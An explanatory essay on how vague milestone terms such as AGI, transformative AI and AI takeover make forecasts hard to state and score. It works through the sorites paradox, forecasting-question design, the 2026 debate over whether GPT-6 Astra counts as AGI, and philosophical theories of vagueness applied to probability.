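# How vague thresholds and overlooked intermediate outcomes distort forecasts of AI milestones

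## AI milestones as yes-or-no questions

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually concern a milestone, meaning a level of ability, or of effect on the world, that AI either has or has not reached by some date. Three milestones come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists competing definitions in *The term AGI is almost useless*, and the closest to this one is credited to Google DeepMind: "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) gave that definition for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conceded that it left a great deal to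 judgment. A colleague, Muehlhauser (2019), reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. In an AI takeover, people lose decisive control over the future to AI systems. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the term for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power.

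None of these terms has a clear boundary, and the people who use them know it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed the same briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Information Age ran the headline *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Forecasters still attach exact-looking numbers to these terms.

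### How forecasters state a timeline

The simplest kind of forecast gives a probability by a date. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Other forecasts fix the probability and give the year. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. They described AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median of the 59 answers was 2033. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

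Both kinds of answer come from one curve, *F(t)*, which gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone arrives on or before date *t*. The probability of AGI by 2035 is *F*(2035). The median date is the year *m* at which *F(m)* = 0.5, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by *m* as to arrive later or never. An 80% interval runs from the year at which *F* reaches 0.1 to the year at which it reaches 0.9.

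Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has published a probability curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, describes it. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval stretches from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030" would badly underestimate Kokotajlo's uncertainty. Ord's own curve, for transformative AI, is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

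*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that anyone who gives AGI even a small chance of never arriving has no finite average date for it, because the "never" cases have no year to average. This is a technical reason to quote medians instead, which exist as long as the total chance of arrival is above one half. The middle half of the summit's answers to the 50% question ran from 2031 to 2036. That range shows how far respondents disagreed about their medians, and each respondent's own probability distribution could be much wider.

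All of these figures depend on the assumption that there is a date, *T*, on which AGI goes from absent to present. Ord thinks that even after AI has passed someone's own threshold, they might struggle to specify the year it happened.

### The heap and the task list

A vague term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the millimetre would not help, because whether a term applies in a borderline case can remain unsettled even when someone knows all the relevant facts.

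Vagueness is harmless in most conversation, but it generates a very old paradox. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name, the sorites, comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) runs, in substance, as follows:

1. A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
2. If one grain is not a heap, neither are two.
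3. If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
4. The same holds at every later step, up to this one: if 999,999 grains are not a heap, neither are a million.
5. So a million grains are not a heap.

Each premise looks plausible on its own, and the argument only repeats the step "if A then B; A; therefore B", yet the conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

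The paradox requires a series of cases ordered by what decides whether the word applies (the number of grains, for a heap). Neighbouring cases must differ so little that the word seems to fit both or neither, which philosophers call tolerance. The word must also clearly fit one end of the series and clearly not fit the other. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument has a flaw, but they disagree about what it is. In standard logic, anyone who rejects one of the middle premises has to accept that some exact number of grains is not a heap while that number plus one is.

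AI has all three ingredients. Suppose someone lists 1,000 tasks that together cover human cognitive work, and a system learns, one task at a time, to do them as well as people do.

1. A system that can do none of the tasks is not AGI.
2. For any number *n* from 0 to 999, if a system that can do *n* of the tasks is not AGI, then a system that can do *n* + 1 of them is not AGI either.
3. So a system that can do all 1,000 tasks is not AGI.

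The second premise is as plausible here as it was for wheat. A system that can do 612 tasks does not become a general intelligence when it learns a 613th, such as reconciling a supplier's invoices. But the conclusion is false, because a system that can do everything on the list matches people across cognitive work, which is what "AGI" was supposed to mean. If we instead start with that system and remove one task at a time, the same reasoning implies that a system with no abilities is AGI.

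One could object that some tasks, unlike grains, are much bigger than others, and that the second premise fails at one of them, perhaps the ability to learn an unfamiliar job without help. That would give the concept a sharp boundary if the ability arrived all at once. But it could just as well arrive by degrees. A system might need a year of practice to pick up a new job, then a month, then an afternoon, and the same puzzle would arise over how short the practice has to be.

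Writing down a number does settle the argument. A threshold is the point on a scale at which a milestone counts as reached, and the summit's organisers set theirs at 90% of roles. They had to choose a number because nothing in the phrase "general intelligence" favours 90% over 85% or 95%. Anyone who uses the phrase without choosing a number leaves the threshold undefined.

Vague terms can still be useful. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan for the stretch inside it and bring ropes, although nobody can say at which step they entered. Toner uses nearly the same image but argues that the word now misleads more than it helps, because today's best systems have met some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Both agree that the vagueness causes more trouble as AGI gets closer. If the blurred zone takes five years to cross, it matters little to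 a forecast whose interval spans fifty years, but most of a forecast whose interval spans three may depend on what the forecaster means by the word.

### Vague, ambiguous or merely unknown

Two other problems look like vagueness but call for different remedies. One is ambiguity, where a term has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be vague or sharp. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, whatever their age, or a young person. A speaker can clear this up by saying which one they meant, but that doesn't settle borderline cases of "young person", because no particular birthday ends childhood. Someone who announces that "child" means "under eighteen" is proposing a new rule for the word.

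"Doom" is ambiguous in this way. People in the AI industry trade estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe for humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who report 10% and 40% may therefore not disagree about the future. Asking them which outcome they mean removes the ambiguity, but loss of control would still be a vague threshold because people can lose control over society a little at a time.

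Ignorance of the facts is different from vagueness. The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives median forecasts for when a model will first succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions), and the best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The two groups disagreed about something a test can settle. With the task list, by contrast, someone could know exactly which 700 tasks a system can do and still not know whether to call it AGI. Some philosophers hold that vagueness is also a kind of ignorance, about where a word's true boundary lies. Even if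 they are right, no further test of the system would find that boundary.

A single forecast can have all three problems. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, because the computer scientist is talking about the first system with the ability and the economist about its effects on the economy. Even after they clarify this, the computer scientist still has to say how much ability would count as AGI, and the economist how large an effect would count as major.

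### What a forecasting question leaves out

A forecasting question is a question about the future written so that someone can later settle it and score the answers. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, publishes two main types that matter for AI milestones. A binary question asks whether something will happen by a date, and a date-range question asks when it will happen. Each comes with a resolution rule, the written test for settling it. Metaculus likens the rule to a legal contract because forecasters' scores depend on it. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to define every term, imagine borderline cases, and write down in advance how those cases should resolve.

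Authors often fail to do so, even with homely subjects. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Neither had to define intelligence. Yet as the deadline approached it was unclear what "regularly" required, what counted as selling and what counted as a restaurant, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* records that an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus has a procedure for questions it cannot settle fairly. If it is too unclear what happened, or the rule does not cover the case, the question can close as "Ambiguous", with neither a yes nor a no, and nobody receives a score. (The label is a little unlucky, since the culprit is often a vague term and not an ambiguous one.)

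This problem is most likely to arise with intermediate outcomes, which are possible futures between the clear occurrence of a milestone and its clear absence. AI takeover has many of these. Bales separates several ways in which people could lose power to AI systems, including losing the capacity to build a decent life and losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and he treats the loss of influence as a matter of degree. For example, people might be well fed, housed and free to see their friends while AI systems make nearly all the large decisions and human governments can still block a few. It is unclear whether that would count as a takeover. The summit survey's respondents faced a similar problem when its organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered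 human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The median answer was 25%, but that figure does not show how much of the probability was for extinction and how much was for futures in which people lose power but live comfortably.

Suppose Ana thinks that by 2035 there is a 30% chance of AI that everyone would call AGI, a 25% chance of AI that nobody would, and a 45% chance of something in between. Asked for the probability of AGI by 2035, she can honestly give any answer from 30% to 75%, because the question leaves open how much of the middle counts as a yes. Real surveys show similar swings. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of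 labour.

Another forecaster, Ben, gives 60% to clear AGI, 35% to clear absence and only 5% to the middle. Ana and Ben might both answer 62%, even though they expect very different worlds. For someone planning a pension system or a safety programme, that difference could matter more than their shared number, but a yes-or-no question doesn't record it. The question also doesn't prompt Ana to think about the middle, and a forecaster who has never pictured those outcomes cannot weigh them.

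Anyone who writes or uses such a forecast therefore needs to find which parts of the milestone term are vague and decide what a probability can mean when the answer may never be a plain yes or no. They then need to measure how far a change of definition moves the forecast, list the outcomes between yes and no, write a threshold that a judge could apply, and break the question into parts. Borderline cases will still turn up, and somebody has to settle them and score the forecasts. Transformative AI and AI takeover are hard enough cases to test the whole procedure, and the evidence that it improves forecasts also needs weighing.

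## Finding where a milestone term is vague

Definitions of AGI usually contain vague words of their own. "As capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks count as "most". It is easier to start from examples than from a definition, because people can sort examples long before they can state the rule they are following.

1. Write down about ten concrete cases. For AGI these are AI systems, some real and some invented. For transformative AI or AI takeover they are futures, each a sentence or two long.
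2. Sort the cases into clear yes, clear no and borderline, without looking at any definition. If several people will use the forecast, they should sort separately and then compare.
3. Ask of each borderline case whether a missing fact is holding up the verdict. If so, replace the case with two, one for each way the fact could turn out, and sort again.
4. Change one feature at a time in whatever is still borderline, until the case becomes a clear yes or a clear no. The feature that moves it is a source of vagueness.

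For AGI, a pocket calculator is a clear no, and so is a chess program. A system that can learn any intellectual job and do it unsupervised, as well as the best people in the field, is a clear yes. Here are some cases in between:

- a system that can do 85% of today's office jobs
- a system that can do anything a good professional can, but forgets everything overnight
- a system that matches an average school-leaver at everything and a specialist at nothing
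- a thousand narrow programs, with a switchboard that sends each request to the right one

The 85% system is borderline because whether it qualifies depends on where the cut-off falls on one scale. Most people would say that a 99% system qualifies and a 20% system doesn't, so the question writer has to pick a number in between.

With the forgetful system, the trouble is the weighting of several abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities and give each a tenth of the total:

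score = 0.1 × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₁₀), where each *a* runs from 0 to 1.

GPT-4 scores 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scores 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. A system with zero for memory and full marks for everything else would score 90%. If memory's weight rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 0.7 equally, the same system would score 70%. If the weakest ability set the score, because someone who forgets everything overnight can't hold down a job, it would score zero. All three rules give 100% to a system with full marks throughout, so the choice between them matters only if the threshold is below 100%.

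Some people set the threshold for generality below success at every task. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system could meet this threshold while failing any two of the tasks, however badly.

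The school-leaver system is borderline because "human" doesn't name a comparison group. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which the AGI Society includes in its review, separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance and sets the levels by percentile: a "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject individuals as the yardstick and argue that human intelligence is collective. Their standard is much higher, and no single person would meet it.

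The comparison group can also change without anyone saying so. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the Marcus–Brundage list as a way to make "well-educated adult" tangible, but one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

The switchboard brings out two meanings of AGI. It covers every task on its list, so it looks general, but it can't do anything its builders left off. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses the term to mean generality, so he thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Many others use it to mean human-level or even superhuman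 ability. They all have to say which meaning they intend, because choosing a numerical threshold won't reconcile them. A forecaster who needs both meanings should ask a separate question about each.

### GPT-6 Astra as a borderline case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age, Greg Brockman told reporters that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

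Brockman was more precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He claimed that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. Read literally, this claim is as much about people as about AI, and a survey could check it.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. (OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.) In March, however, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, defining it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg notes that Huang didn't mention this test in the September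 post.

The most prominent evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between them is the harness, the software that passes information to a model and stores its work. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness.

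Many outlets compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

Either score is defensible. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not. But a person playing the games doesn't lose their train of thought between moves, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. Nobody disputes the measurements, but "Astra" can mean the model or the model plus its software, so "Astra is AGI" would be ambiguous even if "AGI" were precisely defined.

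ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Efficiency can be measured in several ways, including the number of actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. Measured by cost, however, the 99.9% run was less efficient than people. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on it, while the human testers cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses. The same money would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts, and the benchmark has far fewer games than that. Efficiency can also be measured by the amount of training data. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, thinks today's systems fall short on this measure because a truly intelligent one would not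 need to read the whole internet.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it adds in its report that the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". He was treating the question as unanswered, which is different from calling Astra a borderline case.

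A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with decades of proposed tests. These ranged from Alan Turing's imitation game to Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. The society reported that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had yet evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

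### Disagreements about facts and about the boundary

The table sorts the main points of contention about Astra by asking what would settle each one.

| Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could Astra create a $1 billion company? | Fact | Letting it try |
| Does Astra fail at simple things that a child can do? | Fact | Looking for such tasks |
| Would a few such failures disqualify it? | Boundary: weighting | A rule for how far strengths make up for gaps |
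| Must it match a typical adult or the best in each field? | Boundary: comparison group | Naming the group |
| Are eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks enough? | Boundary: cut-off | Choosing a number |
| Is breadth enough without expert skill? | Boundary: two meanings of "AGI" | Asking about each separately |
| Did it score 62.7% or 99.9%? | Two meanings of "Astra" | Naming the set-up |

Settling a fact often doesn't end a disagreement. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Suppose someone finds ten. Walsh, who judges Astra against all human cognitive capabilities, would conclude that it isn't AGI. Someone who requires only most of those capabilities could accept all ten failures and still call it AGI.

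Some of the factual evidence is also about the wrong system. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising a model while it moved old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he was using GPT-5.6 rather than Astra. The opposite mistake is to credit Astra with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI attributes the proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra to formalise and verify it.

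Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But an unstable definition still allows a verdict on clear cases. A calculator is not AGI, and a system that outdid every expert at everything would be. The instability prevents a verdict only on the cases in between, where it is as much a reason to withhold "no" as to withhold "yes".

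### The argument that AGI had already arrived

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models were AGI. They accept that the concept is vague and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). But they say people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

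They argue largely that machines should be judged by the same evidence as people, who credit one another with general intelligence based on conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The best models had already met the first two standards, and since few humans would meet the third, the four think it unfair to demand it of a machine. They also hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike mind.

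The fact that a system sometimes states falsehoods with confidence doesn't by itself show that it isn't AGI, because people do this too and are generally intelligent.

Inferring general ability from a sample of abilities is less reliable for a language model than for a person. In people, abilities tend to go together. Someone with a mathematics olympiad medal can almost certainly move a music library from one service to another without three hours of supervision, so the medal is evidence of much more than mathematical ability. The same medal is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities. The same result can therefore support different conclusions about a person and a model, and it isn't prejudice to require more evidence for the model.

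Philosophers raised other objections in the comments at Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Whether this matters to a forecaster depends on the forecast's purpose. An economist forecasting unemployment can ignore it, because a look-up table that did everyone's job would put just as many people out of work as an intelligent system would. Daniel Story noticed that the paper starts with a standard tied to human tasks ("almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do") and later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias. So the abilities that count change partway through the argument.

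The *Nature* piece shows at most that current systems are AGI on one sharpening, meaning one admissible way of drawing an exact boundary for a vague term. Because it concedes that every exact threshold is arbitrary, it can't also show that people who draw the line somewhat higher are mistaken.

### Whether the word is still useful

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord writes that AGI is "already getting a bit misty". He would set the bar higher than the *Nature* piece does, but he agrees that the matter is debatable. In his comparison, hikers who brought ropes for a cloud can't name the step that took them into it, but once they have climbed above it, they all agree that they were inside.

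Ord's comparison refutes the claim that a concept without a sharp boundary is useless. It doesn't show that "AGI" is a good concept for someone living at a time when it's unclear whether AI systems qualify, and Ord doesn't claim that it does.

Helen Toner thinks the term AGI has outlived its usefulness, mainly because AI progress has been jagged. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the choice between them would hardly have mattered. Instead, Toner notes, serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Astra scores 97.6% on very hard mathematics and 41.4% on an automation benchmark, so it is well past the threshold by one measure and perhaps short of it by another.

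Toner would rather people named the change they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Using these terms instead of "AGI" would remove a good deal of ambiguity, but they would still be vague. If we apply the sorting procedure to "AI as adaptable as humans", we still have to decide which humans to compare the AI with and where to set the cut-off.

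One advantage of the replacement terms is that each is linked to a consequence. Toner mentions adaptable AI because it could lead to massive and permanent job losses, and self-sufficient AI because it could do without people. A forecaster choosing a cut-off can then ask how adaptable AI would need to be before those job losses followed. The answer will be rough, but it gives a reason to prefer one cut-off to another, which the phrase "general intelligence" does not. Ord similarly replaces AGI with transformative AI in his own forecast, and ties the term to AI's effects on the world.

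## Deciding what the probability of a vague claim means

Even a well-chosen milestone term nearly always has some borderline cases, though fewer than a careless one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030. The forecast's meaning is clear if 2030 ends with a system that everyone would call AGI, or with nothing close to one, but if it ends with a borderline system, it isn't obvious what the 40% was a probability of.

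The following example is invented. Clara has a list of tasks that together cover human cognitive work. Her measure of capability, *x*, is the percentage of those tasks that the best AI system can do as well as people at the end of 2030. She regards anything below 70% as clearly not AGI and anything from 90% up as clearly AGI. Anything in between is borderline. She expects:

- a 25% chance of a clear yes
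- a 45% chance of a borderline system, with every value from 70% to 90% equally likely
- a 30% chance of a clear no

As with Ana's forecast, the answer depends on how much of the middle counts as a yes. Clara's runs from 25% if none of it does to 70% if all of it does, and is 47.5% if borderline systems count half, although no fact is in dispute. In general,

P(AGI) = 25% + *w* × 45%,

where *w* is the average weight of a borderline case and lies between 0 and 1. A weight of one third gives exactly 40%. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about what *w* measures, and some of them think that Clara shouldn't use one at all.

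The formulas below use Clara's probability density *f*(*x*). The area under *f* between two values of *x* is her probability that the true value lies between them.

### Epistemicism: a boundary nobody can find

On the usual view, vague concepts really do have borderline cases. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1994) compares a vague concept to a blurred shadow, with the borderline cases in its penumbra. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think vagueness is only a gap in our knowledge. On their view, "AGI" has a sharp boundary *b*, perhaps at 83.6% of the tasks, but nobody can discover where it is. One premise of the sorites argument would therefore be false, and we couldn't tell which.

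For an epistemicist, "there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2030" is an ordinary probability of an ordinary fact. Clara is unsure of two things, how capable AI will be and where the boundary is, and she combines them:

P(AGI) = ∫ *f*(*x*) · P(*b* ≤ *x*) d*x*

For each possible level of capability, she multiplies its probability density by the chance that the boundary lies at or below that level, and adds up the results. (This assumes that the level AI reaches is independent of where the boundary is.) Égré's *Vagueness* (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies the same idea to "tall". If the threshold for a man is normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm has a 50% chance of exceeding it and a man of 185 cm about 84%. Plotted against height, this probability forms a smooth S-shaped curve, even though each possible threshold is sharp.

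If Clara thinks the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 90%, the chance that a borderline system has passed it averages one half, and she reports 47.5%. She might instead think that the boundary is more likely to be near the top. One curve that expresses this is

P(*b* ≤ *x*) = ((*x* − 70) / 20)², for *x* between 70 and 90.

A system that does 75% of the tasks then has a 6% chance of being AGI, one that does 80% has a 25% chance, and one that does 85% has a 56% chance. The average over the borderline region is one third, so Clara reports 40%.

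On Williamson's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a boundary could fall at 83.6% because meaning depends on use. All the dispositions of all the speakers of a language jointly fix the boundary, but nobody could survey them all, and nobody knows how they determine it. Inspecting the cases carefully wouldn't help either, because knowing that a shade is blue requires a margin for error, which means that very similar shades must be blue too. Someone who applies "blue" to a shade right beside the boundary may be correct, but only by luck, so they don't know that the shade is blue.

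If the way people use a word fixes its boundary, a change in use can move that boundary. An epistemicist who forecasts AGI by 2030 has to say whether "AGI" means what speakers mean by it now or what they will mean in 2030. If companies spend four years calling their products AGI, the boundary could drop even if the products don't improve. Writing "AGI, as people use the word in December 2026" keeps such a change from affecting the forecast, though the forecaster would still not know where the boundary is.

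Most philosophers find such a boundary hard to believe in. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, accepts that we may never be able to know some facts, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole. But he finds it "beyond belief" that, once we know everything about Joe's money, there is another hidden fact about whether Joe is rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the function that maps a word's use to its boundaries must also be unknowable, because we could recognise the right function only by checking that it gave the right boundaries.

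Epistemicists can reply that failing to find a boundary is weak evidence that there isn't one. Baumgaertner, in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, describes a simple classifier that stores three examples of middle-aged people, aged 40, 47 and 50. It accepts anyone from five years below the youngest example to five years above the oldest, which is 35 to 55. When it is given a 53-year-old, it accepts them and adds 53 to its examples, so it then accepts people up to 58. The classifier has a sharp boundary at every moment, but looking for the boundary moves it. Baumgaertner proves that a system of this type can locate its own boundaries only to a limited precision, and argues that people plausibly resemble it.

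This is a reason to be cautious about arguments from introspection, but not a reason to think that "AGI" has a sharp boundary. Speakers disagree so widely about the word that their usage seems unlikely to put the boundary at 83.6% rather than 83.7%. Even if it has one, no evidence could show Clara whether the boundary is more likely to be near the top of the region or equally likely to be anywhere in it, and her forecast changes by 7.5 percentage points depending on which she assumes.

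### Supervaluationism: true on every sharpening

Kit Fine's 1975 theory assumes that speakers never settled where a vague term's boundary lies, so there is no fact about its location to be ignorant of. A vague term has many admissible sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Clara's sharpenings are the possible cut-offs *t* from 70% to 90%. Each one turns her question into a precise one with an ordinary probability:

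P*ₜ* = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* at or above *t*

The probability is 70% for a cut-off of 70%, 47.5% for a cut-off of 80% and 25% for a cut-off of 90%. A supervaluationist reports the lowest and highest of these figures, so Clara's forecast is "25% to 70%". A bare "40%" would be right for a cut-off of about 83.3%, but a forecaster should not give it without stating a cut-off.

The theory keeps standard logic. "Either there will be AGI by 2030 or there won't" is true on every sharpening, so Clara can be certain of it, even if the year ends with a borderline system and neither half of the sentence is true. But "some exact percentage is the lowest that counts as AGI" is also true, because every sharpening has one. Critics ask how there can be a lowest percentage if no particular percentage is the lowest. Supervaluationists answer that the sentence means only that every sharpening has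 some exact cutoff.

Field raises a different problem. An admissible sharpening has to include every clear case and exclude every clear non-case, so we need to understand "clear" before we can use the theory to explain it. Field takes this circularity seriously but doesn't think it defeats the theory, because we understand "not" even though nobody can define that word in simpler terms either.

A more pressing concern for a forecaster is whether an interval 45 points wide gives any guidance, which depends on the decision. A ministry that would fund a retraining scheme at any probability above 20% can go ahead, because every sharpening gives at least 25%. If its threshold were 50%, some sharpenings would favour the scheme and others wouldn't, so the ministry would have to ask which systems would put people out of work.

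A 25% to 70% interval can also come from someone with a sharp definition and thin evidence. Philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with imprecise credence, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, compares the two approaches and finds that both may be able to support a plausible theory of decision. More evidence would usually narrow the interval of someone with a sharp definition, but it can widen an interval that comes from a vague definition. If Clara learned that the best system would do exactly 80% of the tasks, her interval would widen to 0% to 100%, because that system is AGI on every cut-off up to 80% but not on any higher one. Forecasters should therefore say whether an interval reflects missing facts or an unsettled definition.

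### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists, such as Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas Smith, hold that a claim can be partly true. "This system is AGI" is true to degree 0 for a system that is clearly not AGI, to degree 1 for one that clearly is, and to some degree in between for a borderline case.

Smith's thesis is that a degree of belief is an expected truth value. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, explains it with a man called Don, who has one of two heights. If Don has the first height, "Don is tall" is true to degree *d*₁, and if he has the second, to degree *d*₂. Someone who gives the first height a probability of 0.8 should believe that Don is tall to degree 0.8*d*₁ + 0.2*d*₂. With a continuous scale, and with *v*(*x*) for the degree to which "AGI" is true of a system at level *x*, the formula becomes

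degree of belief = ∫ *f*(*x*) · *v*(*x*) d*x*.

If *v*(*x*) follows the same squared curve as before, Clara gets 40% again. Smith interprets this figure as an average of how true the claim will turn out to be.

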